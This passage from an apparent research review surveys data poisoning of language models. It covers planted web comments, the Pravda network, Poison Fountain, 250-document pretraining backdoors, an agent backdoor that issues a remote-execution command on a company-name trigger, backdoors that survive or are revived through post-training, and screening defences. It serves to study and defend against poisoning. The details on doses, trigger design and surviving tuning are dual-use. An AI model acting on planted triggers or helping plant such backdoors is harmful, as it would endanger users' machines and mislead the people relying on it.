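| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

All the pretrained models shifted by about the same amount at the highest poisoning rate, but the larger ones shifted more at the lowest rate. Instruction tuning then removed much more of the effect from the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Each pair of companies had only 20 test questions, so the remaining shifts of one to three points in the largest models could easily be due to chance.

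The figures in the table come from poisoned text laid out like a conversation with a chatbot, which a filter could easily recognise. When the researchers removed the labels to make the text look more like an ordinary comment, it influenced the pretrained models almost as strongly, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed no effect after tuning.

For the largest model, which trained on about 52 billion tokens, even the lowest rate of 0.001% is roughly 520,000 tokens, or about ten thousand comments of the length used in the simulation. All of them would have to pass the filters and support the same company. The experiment shows that planted claims can shift a small pretrained model, but it gives little reason to think that a realistic number of comments would noticeably change how a finished chatbot describes Renault.

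Commercial models are hundreds of times larger than these, so we cannot conclude that large models are safe. 凤凰网's news report *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (November 2026) describes an experiment in which larger models were more vulnerable to a backdoor planted during pretraining, and clean post-training did not remove the backdoor.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence models through web text is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had over 190 sites, and that the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than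 doing their own reporting. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, a tactic now called LLM grooming.

The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit that seemed to confirm the warning. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, on 15 false stories that the network had promoted (Shumlianskyi, 2025, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*). The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers.

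*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a much lower figure. In April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each question from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, with some overlap between the two groups. Most of the answers that cited Pravda said the claim was unverified or disputed. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that repeated a false claim only to label it as disinformation.

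They attribute their results to data voids, subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. Nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came in answers to very specific questions, where a search would find little else. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations in answers to all kinds of questions.

This last step is weak because planted text should have most influence where nobody else has written about the subject, whether the model finds it in a search or learns it in training. A data void may be what makes grooming possible, and the researchers acknowledge that people can create such voids on purpose. Their study is more convincing as evidence that ordinary users seldom encounter this material, though it is small, as they say, and three quarters of its questions were narrow.

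Neither audit shows whether Pravda articles changed any model's weights, since the chatbots could have found the articles by searching the web. Two other cases show how easily people confuse search with training. *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes how a journalist published a made-up ranking of the tech reporters best at eating hot dogs. Google's chatbot repeated it within 24 hours. That is far too fast for pretraining, so, despite the title, the chatbot must have found the page through search. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that plants false stories for AI systems to pick up. The group's reported success was a false claim about Donald Trump's death that appeared in DuckDuckGo's AI summary of search results.

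Developers can remove known propaganda sites from their training data, as the team behind TildeOpen, a multilingual model, did with the Pravda network's domains. This reduces the last factor in the formula to zero for those sites, but the same stories appear elsewhere. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a list of known propaganda sites on search results in several languages. The list missed most of the documents that supported Russian propaganda, because many were on mainstream sites.

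### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a project that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to feed its material to AI companies' crawlers. The people who run it openly say that they want to damage AI models. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website as saying that machine intelligence is a threat to the human species. An unnamed source told *The Register* that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Landymore doubted whether many websites would join and whether AI companies would have trouble filtering out the material.

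Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since tested some of this in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 samples of the project's output, a mix of code and text that resembles technical documentation. Three people checked 322 of the samples and found errors in 68%, such as invented facts and faulty program logic. Most of the samples were otherwise well formed and read like normal code or prose.

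The researchers then searched the six Common Crawl crawls from January to June 2026 and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, all from the developer's own site. That is a tiny number in an archive of billions of pages. They also checked another site that had joined the project, but Common Crawl had no record of it. There may be more documents, because the service produces new text for every request, which makes copies on other sites hard to recognise.

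How much planted material would survive filtering depends on its type and the filters. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's samples through copies of four public filtering systems. The one designed for code passed 93.6% of the programs, close to the 95.0% it passed for real code from GitHub. About two thirds of the programs contained errors, both before and after filtering. However, this system takes code from shared repositories, so someone would have to upload the programs there first. The three systems for web text, none of which checks whether statements are true, passed 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the prose. This wide range suggests that the 5.5% in Graf and colleagues' formula could be very different for another developer.

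Nepenthes, a similar project, traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages, mainly to waste their time. Zhang and colleagues searched 443 million documents and found one of its pages in FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset. A single page of nonsense is harmless, but it shows that text from these tools can reach a finished training set. The Poison Fountain and Nepenthes pages in Common Crawl came from addresses that people had posted on Reddit, so developers who read those discussions could have blocked those addresses.

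### Measured effects on trained models

Nobody has publicly measured an effect of the Pravda network or Poison Fountain on a trained model. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material they collected, and the chatbot auditors could not inspect the training data. As with forged ratings, a developer would have to train the model with and without the planted material to measure one, and repeating the pretraining of a large commercial model would be extremely expensive.

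The closest evidence concerns propaganda written for people. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

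To test the effect of such text, the researchers gave Llama-2-13b, an open model, additional pretraining on it. After only 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were, nearly 80% of the time, more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. This was a causal effect in a model ten times the size of the largest one that Graf and colleagues trained. But the documents were concentrated at the end of training, where they probably have more influence than the same number scattered through an ordinary web crawl.

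The evidence for commercial models is indirect. When Waight and colleagues asked the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also described governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. State media in the training data would explain both patterns, but so might other differences in what people write in each language, especially where censorship silences critics.

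Smaller languages are probably more exposed, because they have less other text to dilute what a government publishes. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur. A government that publishes that much of a language's web text can influence models without posting comments on other people's sites.

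## How much poisoned data is needed and whether the effect lasts

Suppose 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a small model, and the developer then trains a larger model on twenty times as much text. If success depends on the poisoned share of the data, the attacker now needs 5,000 documents. If it depends on the number of poisoned documents, 250 are still enough, and a larger training set offers no protection. It may even help the attacker, because collecting more pages gives outsiders more places to plant text.

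### The 250-document experiment

Most earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by pretraining models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

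The poisoned documents taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers detected the gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the average token had a 1% chance of coming next. If adding the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was noticeably worse and the attack had succeeded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The effect generally appeared once a model had trained on between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text it had also trained on.

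The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the standard dataset for the smallest and largest models, that is

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%.

The poisoned documents made up 0.007% of the smallest dataset, which had 6 billion tokens. The attack still worked when the same documents made up a share about 22 times smaller.

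Anthropic, which took part in the study, published curves for 250 poisoned documents that even show the weakest effect in the smallest model. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 in the two largest models. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on. If so, the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant partly because these two effects happened to cancel out between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and they may not cancel out in much larger models. But the amount of clean text seems to matter little even when model size stays the same. When the researchers trained the 600-million-parameter model on four times as much clean text, the effect still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents.

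Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. They trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

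The researchers caution that gibberish is a simple behaviour and that more complex ones may need more data. The largest model was far smaller than leading commercial ones, and the study didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into the dataset, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single web page could make the page longer.

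### Results stated as percentages

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had earlier reported their results as percentages. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on data in which 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. They tried to plant four behaviours, each in separate models:

- writing gibberish after a trigger;
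- repeating the private text in a prompt after a trigger;
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger;
- preferring a chosen product or a false fact, such as the wrong answer about which of two rivers is longer, with no trigger at all.

Every attack except the one meant to cause compliance with harmful requests had a measurable effect after clean post-training. For the attack that produces gibberish, which was also tested at lower rates, poisoning 0.001% of the data was enough.

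All these models trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so lowering the percentage of poisoned data also lowered the number of poisoned tokens, and we can't tell from this experiment which mattered. In tokens, its results are close to those of the 250-document experiment. Poisoning worked at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens, but did not clearly work at the next lower rate, or 100,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues failed with 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, and succeeded with 250, or about 420,000. The match is rough because the poisoned texts differed and only Zhang and colleagues measured the effect after post-training.

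Zhang and colleagues argue that 0.1% is a realistic poisoning rate. They multiply the estimated 6.5% of Wikipedia that an attacker could get edits into by Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the training data for OLMo, an open model, which gives almost 0.3%. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so the same calculation gives about 0.004% for that dataset. This is far below 0.1%, but still above the rate that was enough to make models produce gibberish.

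For a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted AI-written medical misinformation in the Pile, a public training dataset. AHRQ PSNet summarises the paper in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, and the team had generated 150,000 within 24 hours.

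The dose was again 0.001%, or a million tokens, but the poisoned model gave harmful answers only somewhat more often, whereas the gibberish backdoor worked reliably. A weak effect can still matter in medicine, particularly if nobody notices it. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. The team also built a program that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships, and in a simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

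### Why both measures can be right

Training data contains a great deal of honest text about vaccines, which can offset a planted claim about them, but no honest text contains a made-up trigger phrase. This probably explains much of the difference between the results.

Suppose one clean document in 100,000 mentions a certain company, and an attacker plants 250 documents that praise it. The table compares this with 250 documents that contain an invented trigger phrase.

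| Clean documents in the dataset | Clean documents that mention the company | Planted share of documents about the company | Planted share of documents with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 71% | 100% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 2.4% | 100% |

A larger dataset contains more honest text about the company, which dilutes the praise, but ordinary text doesn't dilute the trigger. So the number of poisoned documents should matter most for backdoors and for claims about subjects that nobody else discusses. For claims about well-covered subjects, an attacker should need a certain share of the text on that subject, which is usually a tiny part of the whole dataset. The results of *LLM Hypnosis* fit this, since thousands of ratings on other subjects did little to dilute 100 poisoned ones. But none of these experiments planted a fixed number of false claims in pretraining datasets of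 different sizes, so the explanation is untested for pretraining.

Poison that makes a model worse in general does seem to depend on its share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted. They compared each pair's perplexity on clean text and found that the relative increase, Δ, roughly followed

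Δ ≈ *C* ε*ᵃ*,

where ε is the poisoned share of the tokens. *C* and *a* are constants for a given model at a given point in training.

The researchers then analysed a much simpler learner, which estimates many separate quantities from data with some extreme values and cuts off values above a limit. Raising the limit keeps more real information but lets each poisoned example do more harm. One poisoned example can badly distort an estimate when the learner has only a few clean examples of that quantity, but many clean examples largely outweigh the poison.

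In one case the researchers simulated, with the best choice of limit, the damage grew in proportion to √ε when clean examples were scarce and to ε when they were plentiful. Cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth therefore reduced the damage to a tenth when clean examples were scarce and to a hundredth when they were plentiful. (With even more extreme data, the order reverses.) A backdoor trigger resembles an extreme form of scarcity, because there are no clean examples of it. This is only an analogy, because the simple learner is not a language model, and Halder and colleagues say that connecting the two requires assumptions they have not established.

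### What later clean training removes

Most people use a model only after post-training, so a backdoor that disappears at that stage does them little harm. More pretraining on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues tried this on the language-switching models, the backdoor faded slowly, at different speeds depending on how they had mixed the poison into the data. They compared only three cases and drew no conclusion about why the speeds differed.

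Zhang and colleagues trained their poisoned models on clean data, using supervised training and then DPO. Afterwards, the trigger still made the models write gibberish in up to 100% of responses. Without it, they wrote no more gibberish than clean models. In models with more than a billion parameters, the second backdoor exposed more of a private prompt than a well-known handwritten attack did in clean models. Models poisoned without a trigger still leaned towards the planted products and false facts.

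The backdoor for harmful requests was the exception. With the trigger, poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, but they often rambled incoherently, so the poisoned data had some effect. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour, and that a more capable model might learn it from enough poisoned data.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that a backdoor can survive safety training. The study's models learned to write code with security flaws when a trigger was present, and kept doing so after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026). However, Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoor after pretraining, using a large amount of malicious data, which is a much stronger attack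 than adding poisoned text to a web crawl.

Whether the effect lasts may also depend on the type of behaviour. Safety training teaches the model to refuse many harmful requests, so it directly opposes a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. It probably includes little that opposes gibberish, a preference for one brand of printer, or a particular flaw in code. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiment by Graf and colleagues, ordinary instruction tuning removed most of a planted preference for a company from the larger models.

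Nobody has published such a test on a leading commercial model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could run one by putting harmless backdoors into their own large training runs at known rates and checking which survive.

### A backdoor that makes an agent act

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands on a user's computer, so a backdoor in one can do direct damage. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* whether poisoned pretraining data alone could plant such a backdoor. They tried to make the model issue a command that would let an outsider run any program on the user's machine.

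They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that works through typed commands, using three stages of clean post-training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked results.

One type of poisoned document was a sample conversation in which an assistant issued the harmful command. The other type, which worked far better, was ordinary-looking prose that described the command as the normal response to the trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training can replace a behavior learned from sample conversations but doesn't correct false information about how to respond to a situation.

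They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which would work only if the attacker could put it somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which would appear naturally on that company's computers. The table shows how often the finished agents wrote the harmful command after training on the prose documents.

| Parameters | Company name: at least once in 32 attempts | Company name: per attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: per attempt |
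|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The researchers emphasise the figures for 32 attempts because an agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. A user who makes a single request faces the lower, per-attempt risk.

Clean post-training made this backdoor more effective. In the largest model, the 32-attempt figure for the company name rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised training, and it stayed at about that level through the other two stages. The pretrained model had not learned the conversation format that the agent uses. Supervised training taught it that format, which allowed it to act on what it had learned from the poisoned data. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on tests of ordinary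 ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

The test requests may explain part of the gap between the two triggers. The researchers tested the company name on requests for help setting up software, where a command that downloads something is a natural answer. They tested the rare string on unrelated tasks, after removing any that involved downloading or installing. They describe no test of the poisoned models on setup requests without the company name, so it isn't clear how much of the 92.7% depends on the trigger.

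The claim that larger models are more vulnerable is also tentative, because it rests on three model sizes with three training runs each, and results varied widely between runs. For the company name at 1.7 billion parameters, the 32-attempt figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Further single runs by Hu and colleagues with fewer poisoned documents show that 250 is not a universal number. In all five runs with 250 documents, the agents never wrote the harmful command. Those documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so they contained about an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 documents, which contained slightly more text than the gibberish documents, also had almost no effect. The highest rate was 1.4% of requests in 32 attempts, in the largest model. A similar amount of text had reliably produced gibberish in models with up to 13 billion parameters.

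With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the results followed neither the number nor the share:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Harmful command at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Much of this may be due to chance differences between single runs. The middle-sized model did worst, so these runs don't support a steady increase in vulnerability with size.

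### Poison at more than one stage

Clean preference tuning removed a backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, which tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers first trained each model on 24,500 supervised examples, including 4,500 that taught it to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Further training with either DPO on clean data or reinforcement learning with a clean reward model reduced that rate to almost zero.

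The result changed when the attacker also poisoned the preference data, using the same trigger. For the smallest model, the outcomes after DPO were:

| Poisoned share of refusal examples | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Compliance with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |

The paper presents the last row as using the same total budget as the second row, but more effectively. However, the two percentages refer to different datasets, so their sum isn't a meaningful total, and the improvement from 92.8% to 100% is modest.

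The evidence is stronger for reinforcement learning with a reward model. Poisoning only the preference pairs, up to 5% of them, had almost no effect, and the same was true of poisoning only the supervised examples. Poisoning both restored the backdoor in the larger models but not in the smallest. A developer who tested each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both were harmless.

The researchers say that clean preference tuning merely deactivates a backdoor, but most of their results don't show this. In the two-stage tests, poisoned preference data replaced the clean data, so these tests show that poison can prevent the removal of a backdoor, but not that it can revive one that clean training has suppressed. When the researchers used poisoned supervised examples, then clean DPO, then a poisoned reward model, the backdoor largely failed to return.

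When separate attackers used different triggers, their attacks did little to strengthen each other, and the poison from the later training stage had the stronger effect. The main danger is therefore a single attacker who can poison both datasets, for example through a contractor that supplies both sample answers and preference labels.

Clean DPO removed this backdoor but not the one in the agents, though both experiments used preference pairs from HH-RLHF. Those pairs teach a model how to respond to harmful requests, which directly counters the first backdoor, but they have little to do with typed commands.

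### Demonstrated effects and doses

The table gives doses for five kinds of effect. Most of the studies tried only a few amounts, so these are not minimum doses. For insecure code, the table uses the ratings experiment from *LLM Hypnosis*, which has a clearly stated dose.

| Effect | Study | Model size | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents, or 0.0035% to 0.00016% of tokens in the standard datasets | Worked at every size; not tested after post-training |
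| Gibberish after a trigger | Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion parameters | 0.001% of tokens, or 1 million | Survived clean post-training |
| False medical claims | Alber and colleagues | A model trained on 100 billion tokens | 0.001% of tokens, or 2,000 articles | Harmful content up 4.8% |
| False facts and product preferences | Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion parameters | 0.1% of tokens, covering 100 comparisons | Consistent bias after clean post-training |
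| Bias towards a company | Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens | Up 3 to 21 points after pretraining; mostly gone from the larger models after tuning |
| Insecure code | Hillel and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | 200 of 2,000 rated examples | Appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions |
| Unsafe agent actions | Hu and colleagues | 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 0.1% of tokens | 0.7% to 50.9% of attempts with the company-name trigger, after clean post-training |

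## Screening collected data and limiting its influence

In most experiments so far, researchers put poisoned data straight into training. A real developer can intervene when the data arrives, while it sits in the training pool, during training, and before the new model is released. Every check also removes some honest data, much of it scarce, such as a complaint that few other people make or a rating in a language with few speakers.

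### Checks on arrival

If users need an account to send ratings, the provider can limit how many it accepts from each account. With a limit of ten per training run, the 200 planted ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* would require 20 accounts instead of one. As with the limits on voting sites, this only makes an attack more expensive, and it does little if new accounts are free. The limit does almost no harm in English, where the provider has ratings to spare. In Icelandic, however, one conscientious person might supply most of the ratings, and the provider would discard nearly all of that person's ratings.

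A provenance record for a rating might contain a code for the contributor, the time, the collection endpoint and the version of the model that wrote the response. The developer can later add which training runs used the rating. These details don't show whether the rating is honest, but once somebody finds one bad rating, the developer can use them to find the others from the same account and every model trained on them. Companies that separate ratings from user IDs to protect privacy could keep much of this benefit by replacing each ID with a random code, which links a person's ratings without naming the person.

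Developers can also quarantine new data by holding it for a while before training on it. A day's delay would work well for Wikipedia, where volunteers correct most bad edits within that time. Nobody reviews chatbot ratings in this way, so the delay helps only if the developer uses it to check for suspicious patterns, such as a sudden burst of ratings on an obscure subject. Honest users can also cause bursts. For example, thousands of people may complain on the same morning if a chatbot gives the wrong date for an election. Quarantine also fits badly with a fast training cycle like Cursor's.

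There is little public evidence on how many attacks these controls stop or how many honest users they affect. Arena, for example, has published how many votes its filter for repeated prompts removes, but not how many of those votes were dishonest.

### Filters that judge one record at a time

Deduplication would probably have caught many of the planted ratings in *LLM Hypnosis*, but it missed the planted comments that Graf and colleagues studied. Honest complaints about the same mistake also look alike, and a developer who keeps only one of them no longer knows how many people complained.

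Quality filters mostly check whether text is well formed, so they can pass material with planted errors. One code filter, for example, passed nearly all of Poison Fountain's programs.

Outlier detection looks for records that differ from the rest, and its published results are poor. At best, Wan and colleagues removed half of their poison while also losing about 5% of the clean data. On the reasoning traces in *Thought-Transfer*, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 18% of the smoothly blended poison and 14% of the clean traces. At those rates, screening 1,000 traces with 10 poisoned would flag about 140, of which about two would be poisoned.

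Another approach uses influence functions, which estimate how much a particular training example affected a particular prediction. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks on Language Models using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) compares these estimates before and after reversing the sentiment of the text, for instance from praise to criticism. The method relies on poisoned examples responding to this change differently from ordinary ones. The developer therefore does not need to know the trigger or the type of attack in advance, but does need a model that has already trained on the suspect data.

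Screening for harmful content can also miss harmful training data, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed.

### Scoring the contributor

Ten strange ratings from the same person are more informative than one, which may be an accident. Meta studied this in 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that it opened to adults in the United States that August. Users could press thumbs up or down, give a reason for a thumbs-down, and untick a box to keep a conversation out of the research data. Meta had 70,000 conversations within days, according to its launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

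*BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that hired reviewers judged 31% of users' messages bad, and 42% of the bad ones rude or inappropriate. Users who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another, a pattern developers can use to decide which users to trust.

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested several ways of screening collected data. They trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labeled by simulated users, about ten per user. Half of the users were honest, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

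All the filters began with the same procedure. The researchers divided the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeated this for every part and noted where the predictions disagreed with the users. They could then delete individual labels that disagreed, delete everything from users who disagreed too often, or do both. They also tried giving each label the score

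α*f* + (1 − α)*g*,

and deleting those with low scores. Here *f* is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5, the cut-off is 0.5, and a label has an *f* of 0.45. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the score is 0.675 and the label stays. If they average 0.3, the score is 0.375 and the label goes.

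The first three columns of figures below refer to these trolls. The last column refers to "gaslight" trolls, who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe.

| What the filter removed | Wrong labels caught | Share of removed labels that were correct | Classifier's error | Classifier's error with gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | – | 31% | 21% |
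| Individual labels | 68% | 43% | 19% | 31% |
| Whole users | 69% | 33% | 23% | 38% |
| The worst users, then individual labels | 83% | 46% | 12% | 28% |
| Labels with a low combined score | 95% | 48% | 15% | 30% |
| Exactly the wrong labels | 100% | 0% | 8% | 5% |

Combining the two kinds of removal cut the error from 31% to 12%. About 40% of the labels were wrong to begin with, so catching 83% of them at this accuracy also means discarding nearly half of the correct ones. That loss was worthwhile here because the trolls were doing so much damage, but when every user was honest, the same filter raised the error from 4% to 5%.

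Against gaslight trolls, all four real filters made the classifier worse than using no filter. (The last row of the table is an ideal that the researchers could reach only because they knew which labels were wrong.) Deleting whole users raised the error to 38%, even though all the deleted data was mislabelled. Ju and colleagues suspect that the classifier struggled because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages. Similarly, an attacker who chooses a subject that nobody else discusses leaves the filter with no honest data for comparison.

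The researchers also compared two methods on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Once again, taking a user's other messages into account helped identify bad ones. However, both methods relied on a classifier that detects unsafe language, and someone trying to plant a belief has good reason to avoid such language.

The following year, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) described the successor, BlenderBot 3x. The researchers analysed 227,637 conversations and called one adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this admittedly arbitrary rule, 26% were adversarial. They trained a reward model on users' feedback and hired reviewers' judgments, then used it to train the chatbot. Reviewers rated 94.4% of the new model's responses as good, compared with 85.3% for the old one. So a developer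 can learn from users even when many are trolls, at least if it also pays for trusted judgments.

The same data shows how hard it is to tell which ratings are false. Most reviewers judged a response to be good in 46% of the cases where users had flagged it as inappropriate, and in 53% of the cases where users had flagged it as nonsensical. A developer who discarded every complaint that most reviewers rejected would have lost about half of these complaints. The earlier paper found that reviewers agreed with 79% of thumbs-downs, but it counted reviewers as agreeing if at least one of the three disliked the response, and it used conversations with a smaller version of the chatbot.

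Complaints from adversarial conversations were about as reliable as those from ordinary ones. Reviewers thought that 50% of the responses flagged as inappropriate in adversarial conversations were actually good, compared with 44% in ordinary conversations, but adversarial users were slightly more accurate when they flagged responses as off-topic or nonsensical. If Xu and colleagues had excluded everyone who was rude, they would therefore have lost useful feedback without making the remaining complaints much more accurate.

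Arena's filter for abnormal voters, introduced in 2025, also judges people by their pattern of behaviour. When Meta trained on heart reactions, it instead left the adversarial feedback in and relied on a separate safety reward.

A contributor score has two weaknesses that better classifiers would not fully remove. A new account has no history to score. The score also measures agreement with a classifier trained on everyone else's contributions, so a person who sincerely and consistently disagrees with the majority looks much like a troll.

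### When clean data completes a backdoor

A developer who uses the filters above also assumes that data can be judged without knowing what it will be mixed with. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. In experiments on small models, some poisoned data that did almost nothing by itself created a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

In the main experiment, a model with instructions to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the same model, Qwen3-8B, on them. Earlier research had found that a model can pick up traits from another model's output, even when the output seems unrelated to them, if both models start from the same weights. The trained model never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added to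 the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Longer training does not explain the difference. With only the poisoned lists and the same number of training steps, the rate stayed at zero. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it reached 4% at most.

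Clarke and colleagues explain the result by what the model treats as the cause of the German. The name Michael and the number task always occur together in the poisoned data, so training can link the German to either. It tends to be linked to the task, the more prominent feature, and that link does not affect ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation.

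They express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the trait that appears when an ordinary question contains the trigger is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*_c)),

where *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The researchers chose 50 and 1,500 as illustrations. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task, it is 76%. With any number of unrelated examples, *q* is 0 and *L* stays at 3%.

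Real clean data behaved roughly this way. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, the German disappeared. The formula does not explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, the other language model in the study, learned the backdoor from poisoned lists alone once it had about 50,000 of them.

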